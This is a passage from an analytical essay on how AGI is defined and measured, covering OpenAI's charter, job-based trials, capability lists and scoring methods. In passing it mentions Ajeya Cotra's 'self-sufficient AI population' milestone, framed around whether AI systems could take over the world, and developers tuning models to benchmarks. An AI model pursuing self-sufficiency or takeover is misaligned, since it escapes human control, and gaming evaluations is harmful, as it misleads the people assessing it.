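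OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported the charter as new that April. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building AGI first. The definition needs to be clear about what would satisfy it, because it determines when this promise applies and later mattered to OpenAI's contract with Microsoft.

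### What the charter's words require

"Highly autonomous" excludes tools that need a person at every step. A calculator does arithmetic better than any accountant, but a person has to decide what to add up. The charter does not specify how much autonomy is required, and human employees are not fully autonomous either, since they ask questions and their managers approve large decisions. A sensible reading would be that the machine needs no more supervision than a competent person in the same job.

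The definition refers to "systems" in the plural and doesn't require a machine to be educable, as Nilsson does. One could therefore read it as allowing thousands of specialised systems that each do only one job but together outperform people at most work. The economic effect would be enormous, but each machine would still be narrow AI. Sarma and colleagues partly address this problem in their version, which requires systems to work at or above human level "across a wide range of domains".

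"Outperform" does not specify which humans a machine must beat or in what respect. If a machine translated contracts exactly as well as the median professional, but in a minute and for a few cents, it would not outperform her on quality. It would also fail the 2017 definition of HLMI, which requires work that is both better and cheaper, although most of her customers would probably switch to it. It would meet Sarma and colleagues' "at or above" standard.

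"Economically valuable" causes a less obvious problem, because the value of work changes when machines can do it. If translation becomes almost free, it will make up a smaller share of all spending on work, and translators will move to jobs that machines cannot yet do. If value is measured by wages at the time, machines could keep taking over occupations without ever doing "most" of the valuable work, because the work that remains valuable is largely the work they can't do. The simplest remedy is to use the list of work as it stood at some date, such as 2018, when the charter came out.

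The charter also doesn't specify whether physical work counts. If it does, a program that works only through a computer can't do cleaning, building, nursing and many of the other jobs that count.

### Three meanings of "most"

Imagine an economy with 100 workers in three occupations.

| Occupation | Workers | Different tasks | Yearly pay per worker | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 30 | 24 | $40,000 | $1.2 million |
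| Cleaner | 60 | 10 | $25,000 | $1.5 million |
| Surgeon | 10 | 6 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |
| All | 100 | 40 | | $5.7 million |

In a hypothetical economy with three occupations, three companies each build a machine that outperforms people throughout one occupation and can do nothing in the other two. The clerk machine covers 60% of the tasks, 30% of the jobs and 21% of the wages; the cleaning machine covers 25%, 60% and 26%; and the surgery machine covers 15%, 10% and 53%. Each company could claim that its machine does most of the work, but the claim would be true by only one of these measures.

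Müller and Bostrom noticed a version of this problem after their survey, and wrote that they should perhaps have specified whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do. In the invented economy, no machine can do most professions, meaning at least two of the three, but the cleaning machine can do the one in which most people work.

Counting tasks is the easiest method to manipulate. If the list divides "operate on a patient" into 40 steps, surgery has 45 of the economy's 79 tasks, and the surgery machine passes the test when measured by tasks as well as by wages. Wages are harder to manipulate, but they partly reflect how scarce a skill is and how well a profession bargains, neither of which has much to do with intelligence. Counting jobs avoids both problems and gives the most weight to the most common work.

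The choice matters even more for a fourth machine, which can do 22 of the clerk's tasks, 9 of the cleaner's and 5 of the surgeon's. That is 90% of all the tasks in the economy. But it cannot do any whole job, so all 100 workers might still have to come in, if only for part of the day.

This vagueness affects real disputes. The commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition, or was basically AGI. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, replied in early 2026 that people can do a number of useful cognitive tasks that the model could not, such as managing a profitable vending machine. One such counterexample refutes a claim about "every" task but is only suggestive evidence against a claim about "most" work. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have to agree on a list of tasks and a way of counting them. Cotra does not consider the question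 very interesting and tries to avoid the term AGI.

### Powerful AI and transformative AI

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. He describes a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. People would, in effect, deal with it as a colleague. They could give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it would complete them on its own, as a capable employee would, asking for clarification when it needed to.

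This definition requires more skill than the charter's, since a machine could outperform the typical worker in most occupations without approaching the ability of a Nobel laureate. It also covers how the machine takes on work, whereas the charter covers the result. It doesn't require a body, though a powerful AI might direct a robot or write instructions for a builder. Sarma and colleagues list a similar standard from the forecasting literature, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

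Holden Karnofsky defined transformative AI in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition sets no level of skill, so a narrow system could qualify if it transformed the production of energy or medicines. Because the change has to actually happen, a machine that could do every job would not qualify if its makers never deployed it. Forecasters have made the definition more precise, for example by requiring a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour.

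In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) present an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Economic growth rises to 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The paper describes these effects as transformative. AI could therefore transform the economy without meeting the charter's definition, because it would not be doing most cognitive work, let alone most work of every kind. The scenario would also fall short of a measure of transformation that requires a tenfold acceleration in growth, since 15% is between seven and eight times a normal rate of about 2%.

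The scenarios come from a model and depend on what the modellers assume about the pace of AI. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. They also surveyed American adults, whose median answers fit a middle scenario in which AI raises GDP by 8% by 2030 and reduces cognitive employment by 4%.

Cotra proposes a milestone that depends on both ability and deployment, a "completely self-sufficient AI population". This means AI systems that, together with their chips, power stations and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, manufacture chips, repair buildings and find new sources of power. The milestone covers every job the machines need to survive, whatever it pays, but excludes jobs that serve only people. Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years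 and more likely than not will within ten. She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. It is less suited to defining "intelligence", because no human being is self-sufficient in this sense and a brilliant system without robots would fail the test.

### One machine in one post

It is hard to test a machine in every occupation, so several people have proposed trials that place a system in a single job. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* argues that the key question about AI has changed from whether it can think to whether it can "hold down a job".

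In Mustafa Suleyman's version, an AI receives $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the proposal's emphasis on a complicated real-world task, but point out that it is narrower than the charter's definition and measures only profit. Profit also depends on luck. If a thousand copies of a mediocre system make risky bets, some of them may reach the million. Passing might be impressive, but nearly every human would fail, including many good shopkeepers, so failing would reveal almost nothing about whether a system is as general as a person.

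In *Toward a Definition of AGI* (Every, 2025), Dan Shipper defines AGI as "intelligence too valuable to shut off", meaning an agent worth running continuously. He compares AI to a child who gradually learns to tolerate longer periods without a parent. People now open a chatbot for one task and then close it, but as they come to trust it with longer work, they leave it running for longer.

The criterion is easy to observe, because owners' decisions show what an agent is worth to them. But it depends on costs. If electricity and chips became cheap enough, an agent that was once too expensive to run overnight would become worth running, without having learned anything. A narrow system can also meet the criterion. A bank's fraud detector does only one thing, but it already runs day and night, and the bank has good reason to keep it on. Continuous operation is better evidence of generality when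 the agent also has to find its own next task, as an employee does when assigned work runs out.

The most carefully designed of these trials is the "Turing-AGI Test", which Andrew Ng proposed in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, works on a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs a task lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

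Ng objects to the usual benchmarks because AI companies know them in advance and at least indirectly tune their models to them, and because any fixed set of questions covers only a small part of intelligence. In his test, the judges can ask for any kind of work, and the candidate does not learn beforehand what it will be. He also objects to Turing's original test because it rewards deception. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges, perhaps more than intelligence did.

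Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but his test requires a machine to do only one work task. A machine that was good only at call-centre work would pass if the judge happened to choose that work. Repeating the trial would fix this. If a machine could do 80% of remote jobs, and the organisers drew jobs at random, it would have an 80% chance of passing one trial but only about an 11% chance of passing ten in a row and a 1% chance of passing 20. Judges who looked for weak points would expose its limits sooner.

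The comparison with a skilled professional is also demanding. An ordinary adult who trained for three days would rarely match someone with ten years in the job. A fairer test of whether a machine is as general as a person would compare it with a newcomer who receives the same training. Ng, however, wants to deflate hype. He thinks companies that promise AGI within a few quarters are using a much lower bar than the public has in mind, and he would be pleased if every current system failed his test.

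### Measurements of paid work

Researchers have already run trials on real work, though on a smaller scale than Ng's. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals write tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing plan. Other professionals compare the machine's answer with a human's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects in fields such as design and architecture, and evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the machine's work. In an Anthropic experiment, a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's office, choosing the stock, setting the prices and dealing with customers while people moved the goods. It lost money in its first run, in 2025.

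These trials get progressively closer to a job. A GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the machine produces one document. A freelance project is larger and usually requires several kinds of file that fit together, but the client still decides what to ask for. A machine running a shop has to notice problems for itself, and a mistake may still cost money days later. A high score on tasks like GDPval's is therefore weak evidence that a machine can run a shop.

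Cotra described this pattern in Planned Obsolescence in early 2026, writing that AI agents surpassed human experts at one-shot tasks but succeeded less often at long, open-ended projects. Systems have improved since then. In November, Hinchcliffe, an industry analyst who advises companies on technology, wrote in *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) that AI was completing entire remote-work projects unassisted. But a machine that completes some projects may still fail at many others. For the charter, the important figure would be the proportion of all such projects that clients accept.

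Workers differ widely in how much time they say AI saves them. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and Anthropic's staff for *The AI expectations gap*. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that tasks suited to AI took them a quarter of the time or less with it, compared with 59% of the staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected this for their own jobs.

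Part of the difference may be real. Anthropic's employees work with computers all day and have early access to strong models, while many Americans drive, cook or care for patients. But the staff also have reasons to believe in their product, and all of these figures are people's impressions, not measured times. Speeding up a task is also different from doing the whole job, because someone who uses a model to finish a report in a quarter of the time still chose the subject, checked the result and took responsibility for it.

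### Tasks and whole jobs

That last point supports a common objection to all these measurements: a job is more than a bundle of tasks. A list of a receptionist's tasks might include answering the phone, booking appointments and greeting visitors, but omit deciding which to do first when all three happen at once, remembering that one visitor is hard of hearing, and taking the blame if a message goes missing.

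Even when the list of tasks is complete, success on separate tasks can overstate success in the job. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a machine does each correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, it completes all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time. This may be one reason agents do better on single tasks than on long projects.

People make mistakes too, but they notice most of them and so can finish long projects. A machine can also check its work, so 36% is not an upper limit. If deciding what to do first is part of the job, an examiner can test that too. The objection counts against tests that add up scores for separate tasks, but Nilsson wanted machines to do whole jobs, and Ng's judge watches the candidate work for days.

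A machine may be unable to do some parts of a job simply because it isn't human. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore those parts, and gave the example of serving on a jury, which has to consist of humans. That seems right for a definition of intelligence, since a brilliant foreigner may also be unable to serve on a jury. But it is not always clear which parts to ignore. Some patients want a human nurse because a machine misses things, which is a matter of ability, but others would want one however good the machine was.

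### Ability and adoption

Another objection is that machines may be able to do most jobs long before they do them. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after firms first adopted electricity. They therefore separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people put it into ordinary use, and society changes measurably. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

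Sarma and colleagues also give reasons to expect a shorter delay this time. Companies can distribute software almost instantly, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Very capable systems might also help with their own adoption. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption by more than a couple of years within the AI industry, which has few rules to follow and is already trying to automate itself. Her claim covers only that industry, and adoption in hospitals or courts could take much longer.

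People can also use a system without making full use of it. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* describes a "capability overhang", meaning that people use only part of what existing systems can do. The typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power for the model's reasoning as the typical user, and applies it to a wider range of tasks. This figure shows that people have taken up the technology unevenly, but it does not prove that the extra work was worth much, and OpenAI benefits when people use more.

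Such delays don't affect whether a system meets the charter's definition or counts as HLMI, since both concern what machines can do, but adoption is still evidence of ability. If a company claims that its system does an accountant's job for a tenth of the price, and two years later no firm has replaced an accountant, the reason may be the law or habit, or the system may make errors that no benchmark detects. The longer firms turn down the savings when they are free to adopt the system, the more likely it is that the system makes such errors.

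### Learning on the job

A qualified new employee is often not much use in the first week because she does not yet know things like which clients pay late or whom to ask for help. She learns these things over the following months, mostly without being taught, and becomes much more valuable. According to Cotra, AI agents still lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. Cotra thinks this helps explain why they do worse on long projects, and does not believe that a better harness or better instructions would close the gap entirely.

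One reply is that an agent can keep notes, such as a reminder that a client pays late, and read them before sending the next invoice. This works well for facts but less well for skills, just as it is hard to learn to drive from written instructions. An agent with thousands of notes also has to find the right one when it needs it. Another reply is that the developer can train the model further on records of its work. That could change the model's skills, and every copy could then benefit from what one copy had done, which is impossible with human employees. But further training usually requires the developer to step in, whereas the new employee learns by doing her job.

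A third reply is that a machine may need less on-the-job learning because its training already covers so much. A model trained on the manuals for every accounting program has less to learn in its first week than a graduate does. This is plausible for work that is similar everywhere, but the training doesn't cover a firm's unwritten habits, which are a large part of what its experienced staff know.

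How much the objection matters depends on the definition. The woman who cannot form new memories might still work as a bookkeeper if she learned the trade before her injury and kept a good diary, but she would have great difficulty training for a new occupation. A machine like her could meet the charter's definition if it already had the skills for most existing jobs. It would fail Nilsson's standard because it would not be educable, and it would probably fail Ng's test on the second day, when the judge expected it to use what it had learned on the first. It would also need its makers' help to keep meeting the charter's definition as jobs changed. If the tax rules changed, for example, it would keep applying the old ones until somebody retrained it or gave it the new rules every day.

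## AGI as a list of human abilities

A capability list defines an AGI as a system that meets thresholds on a fixed set of abilities or tasks. An examiner could test the bookkeeper who cannot form new memories in the same way, by measuring her memory directly, then her arithmetic, reading and reasoning. In a test based on work, whether she passes depends on how much memory the job needs.

### Levels of AGI

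Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" supplies the thresholds but leaves the list of tasks for later. Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and ideas, including Turing's test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. **Capabilities, not processes.** What matters is what a system can do, however it does it.
2. **Generality and performance.** A definition has to cover both how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them.
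3. **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.** A system doesn't need physical skills, but it does need to be able to learn new tasks and to know when to ask a person for help.
4. **Potential, not deployment.** A system that can do the tasks qualifies even if nobody uses it.
5. **Ecological validity.** The tasks should resemble things that people value in real life, even if a computer cannot score them easily.
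6. **A path, not a single endpoint.** Definitions should mark stages along the way, as the standard levels of driving automation do for cars.

The second and sixth principles lead to a grid. Its rows are levels of performance, and its two columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Morris and colleagues gave the examples below in 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems |
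|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
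| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a Competent AGI may be Superhuman at a few of them. Morris and colleagues want developers to publish this mix of levels for each model, partly for safety. A system that became expert in chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous, and a single overall level would hide that.

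The grid also helps classify other people's definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim about the language models of 2023 at Emerging, Shanahan's criterion at Competent and OpenAI's charter at Exceptional. The placement of OpenAI's charter is debatable, because a system that did most jobs better than the median worker would arguably "outperform humans" at them even if it were only Competent.

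An ordinary adult does surprisingly badly on the grid. The Competent level requires at least median performance among people who have the skill, so roughly half of all adults would miss it even if the tasks covered only skills that everybody has.

According to Bloomberg, OpenAI showed its staff its own five-stage scale in July 2024: chatbots, which can converse; reasoners, which solve problems about as well as a person with a doctorate; agents, which take actions for a user; innovators, which help to invent things; and organisations, which do the work of an entire organisation. The stages describe kinds of use more than amounts of ability, and a system need not reach them in order. For example, a model might help to prove a new theorem while still being too unreliable to book a holiday.

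Shane Legg sets a lower bar than most. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do, and reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers everything human minds can achieve, including the work of exceptional people. An ordinary adult meets the minimal standard more or less by design, which is an advantage over the Competent level. Someone still has to list what people can typically do.

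### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult, and lists the abilities this requires. The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. The theory is based on factor analysis, in which researchers give many different tests to many people and look for groups of tests on which the same people do well or badly. They infer that the tests in a group draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges these abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

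Hendrycks and colleagues divide cognition into ten domains worth ten percentage points each. They split each domain into narrower abilities and describe tasks to test them. A total of 100% means AGI. The table gives the scores from the latest version of the paper.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
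| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
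| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Researchers call a profile of abilities jagged when it is far above human level in some tasks and far below it in others. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The profile also shows where a newer model improved. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with 13 of those points coming from reasoning and mathematics. It gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

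The scores are less exact than they look. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks, give examples, and let people judge whether a system can do them. They accept that different graders may arrive at different totals. They also explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every domain, which is much more than having a college degree. An ordinary adult who has forgotten calculus would score below 100%, and so could a machine that is as general as she is.

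The list gives social ability little weight of its own. Understanding what other people believe is worth two points, under reasoning. The list covers empathy under common sense, and reading faces under describing images. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for stating exactly which humans it uses as the standard, but points out that it doesn't specify whether performance on request is enough. A system that answered every question perfectly but never started anything by itself would score 100%, yet many people would hesitate to compare it with a well-educated adult.

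### DeepMind's framework of 2026

DeepMind published its own list in March 2026 in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors include Morris and Legg. The paper argues that earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues' list, leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. It names ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

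Both lists have ten entries, but they overlap only partly. Mathematics makes up a tenth of Hendrycks and colleagues' score, while DeepMind's framework treats mathematical knowledge as part of memory. DeepMind's list includes social cognition as a separate ability but leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks. Burnell and colleagues still want to measure speed separately. They also include things people rarely think of as abilities, such as forgetting outdated information and remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop.

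The bigger difference is in the comparison with humans. Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. For each faculty, they would then report the share of the sample that the system beats. They say the tasks should be private and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The result would be a profile with a margin of uncertainty around each score, and no total score.

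The paper's proposal is still a plan, illustrated with profiles of three invented systems, and no real system has been scored. The paper finds existing tests especially limited for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. It also does not call any particular profile an AGI. A system below the median in any faculty would have significant weaknesses, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many real situations. Even a system at the 99th percentile in all ten would need further scrutiny, since no sample captures everything that people can do.

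A rule that an AGI must beat the median in all ten faculties would exclude most people, even though each separate threshold is only average. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024, or (1/2)^10, would qualify. Human abilities tend to go together, which raises the share. But even if every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, only about one person in 11 would qualify.

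### Lists of feats

Some lists name achievements instead of underlying abilities. Marcus had proposed five tasks in 2022. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of these ten by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, and explain its characters and plot twists.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
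3. Write short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
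9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

A system must complete eight tasks to win, and only seven fall outside the three about prizes, so it has to produce at least one book, screenplay or discovery of prize-winning quality. A very able team of people might manage the other seven tasks, but not that one. The list makes an interesting bet but a poor definition of general intelligence, because almost every human would fail.

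Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, needs criteria strict enough to settle its questions. For a "weakly general" AI, it requires a single system to meet four criteria. The system must pass a conversation test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, and score at least 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission exam, with fewer than ten such exams in its training data. It must also explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

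The question about the first "general AI system" has harder requirements. The system has to pass a two-hour conversation test with text, images and sound, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions when given a suitable robot body. It also has to average 90% on exam questions from dozens of subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. Both questions require a system unified enough to explain, for example, how it solved an exam problem, so a collection of separate programs doesn't count.

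Such criteria are easy to apply, but a single item can decide the result. If a system could do everything else a person can, but nobody had tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the weaker question would stay open. Forecasts on either question therefore partly reflect expectations about its most awkward item.

### What an average hides

Metaculus requires every item, Marcus and Brundage require eight out of ten, and Hendrycks and colleagues add up points. The rule for combining results matters most when a system is jagged. Suppose it scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten:

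(9 × 100% + 0%) ÷ 10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Written as fractions of full marks, that is

(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The system is close to AGI by the first average but not by the second. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss this case, warning that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They advise reporting the full profile of scores along with the total.

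Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues for a stricter average, on the grounds that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so strength in one cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. Fourati uses a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and below 0 it punishes weak domains still more. Fourati takes the average of M(p) for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%, compared with arithmetic means of 58% and 27%. (Fourati's 58% is one point above the figure in the latest version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper.)

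These lower figures depend heavily on how zero scores are handled. A zero would reduce the stricter averages to zero, so Fourati replaces it with a millionth of full marks. The system with nine perfect domains then has a geometric mean of 25%. Using a thousandth instead would give 50%, and there is no psychological reason to prefer one replacement over the other.

The geometric mean also depends on where the borders between domains lie. Hendrycks and colleagues list storing and retrieving long-term memories separately, and GPT-5's zero for storage makes its true geometric mean zero. Merging the two into one domain, scored at their average, would raise the geometric mean to about 54% without any change to the model. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% with the original ten domains would also give about 54%, so redrawing one border has as much effect as a large improvement in memory.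 That improvement would raise the arithmetic mean by only three points, from 57% to 60%, which seems too little for a model that had just begun to remember its users.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) proposes giving the domains different weights. A slow system can still learn and reason, while one that retains nothing can't build on experience, so Reynolds argues that the two failures shouldn't lower the score equally. The paper's illustrative weights are based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, with 14% for reasoning and 6% for speed. But long-term storage gets only 7%, so a system that was perfect except that it couldn't store any memories would score 93%, compared with 90% under equal weights. These weights therefore slightly worsen the problem Reynolds raises.

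Reynolds's other, more useful suggestion is to repeat the tests after delays and under changed conditions. A model might score 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a new session tomorrow. The suggestion rests on the theory that general intelligence is a cluster of abilities together with whatever keeps them working under strain. People have such mechanisms, as when a tired accountant checks her sums twice.

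The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because every one of these averages reaches 100% only when every domain does. It does affect claims about how close a system is, such as "57% of the way to AGI", and those claims have no firm meaning for a jagged system. The woman who cannot form new memories could score up to 90% by one average and 0 by the other. A score of 0 is plainly wrong about her, and a score of 90% doesn't show that she would struggle to learn a new trade. Her profile would show both her strengths and that weakness.

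### Whether abilities go together in machines

Intelligence tests have the same drawback as the bar exam when given to machines. A person who is good at completing number series is usually good at many other things, but a machine that completes them may be able to do nothing else.

*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a student project, a Perl program of about 960 lines that averaged 96.27 on 12 IQ tests, where the average person gets about 100. The program used keywords to identify the type of question and then applied a fixed rule. For a number series, it tried the patterns that test writers like, such as adding the same number each time. For word puzzles, it searched a list of words.

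However, the researchers had to rewrite most of the questions by hand before the program could read them. For questions it couldn't process, such as pictures, they gave it the score that guessing would earn on average. The program averaged about 106 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and about 78 on the other four, with scores of 59 and 60 on two of them. Sanghi and Dowe thought it would be abnormal for one test-taker to score over 120 on one test and under 50 on another. The program's range, from 59 to 112.5, was not much narrower.

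*IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) argues that psychologists have spent a century fitting IQ tests to humans, and that the tests assume many things that almost all humans share. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also doubt that machines have anything like the general factor that psychologists find in people. To find one, researchers need a population to measure, and there is no natural population of machines. An engineer can build a machine that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right.

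This is a serious objection to any short test. It is a weaker objection to a long list, because the examiner doesn't have to infer one ability from another. On Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, the Perl program might score a few points, mostly on series and word puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite studies in which the abilities of different AI systems rise together with the computing power used to train them, so abilities do correlate among machines of similar design. But a correlation across models doesn't guarantee that a model with human-level mathematics has human-level memory, as GPT-5's profile shows.

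The objection also applies within each domain. An examiner can't test every use of visual reasoning, and has to assume that someone who can mentally fold shapes and read charts can also make sense of a cluttered garage. That assumption is fair for people, but for a machine it needs evidence from more varied tasks than a human test would include.

### Training to the test

Developers can also train their models specifically for the abilities on a published list. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI companies sometimes "juice" their numbers by training on material very close to a test. They recommend rewording the questions or using similar ones. They also decline to tie their definition to a fixed set of questions, so that graders can use the best tests available at the time. Burnell and colleagues would keep the questions secret, but outsiders would then have to trust whoever holds them.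 Limiting what goes into the training data is also hard. Metaculus allows no more than ten SAT exams, but a model trained on much of the internet has probably been trained on far more.

Keeping the test questions secret does not hide the categories they come from. A company that knows the list includes mazes and rhythms can generate millions of both for its model to practise on, much as companies seem to have done with ARC puzzles. This is not cheating if the model can then solve any maze, including kinds it never practised, because it has learned to solve mazes, just as children learn by preparing for exams. However, once a model has trained for the list, its listed abilities are no longer a fair sign of its unlisted ones, as they would be in an educated adult.

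When machines master the abilities on a list, researchers naturally change the list. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Each time programs learn to read them, websites make them harder, until some intelligent people can't read them either. A list that researchers rebuild every year from whatever machines still can't do would tell humans and machines apart, but it would gradually stop measuring intelligence. Researchers could avoid this by drawing new tasks from ordinary life without first checking whether current systems fail them.

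### Minds built differently

The tines in Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* are pack animals whose members share one mind. A single tine is about as clever as a wolf. Four or five together exchange thoughts through high-pitched sound, and the pack can reason and converse as a human can. The tines regard only the pack as a person. An AI could be built in the same way, from parts that are intelligent only when connected. An examiner who disconnected them to find out what "the system itself" could do would be testing only the separate parts.

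This matters for real tests because Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to give credit for "capability contortions", where a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. Their main examples are a model that keeps everything in a very long working memory because it can't store anything permanently, and a model that searches the internet because it can't recall facts reliably. They argue that these workarounds are inefficient and brittle, and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

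Where they are right about the breakdown, a test lasting several weeks would reveal it, without any rule about which parts belong to the mind. Such a rule is hard to apply consistently. GPT-5 took the tests in a mode that let it write out its reasoning before answering, which also uses a strength in language to make up for a weakness elsewhere. People who keep diaries do something similar. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often can't separate the parts. An AI like the tines would then take the test as a pack. Burnell and colleagues accept some awkward consequences, such as a model seeming to become more intelligent when somebody gives it a better harness. They also note that a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of searching once the system can look up the answer. They would therefore decide which tools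 to allow for each test, and give the human participants the same ones.

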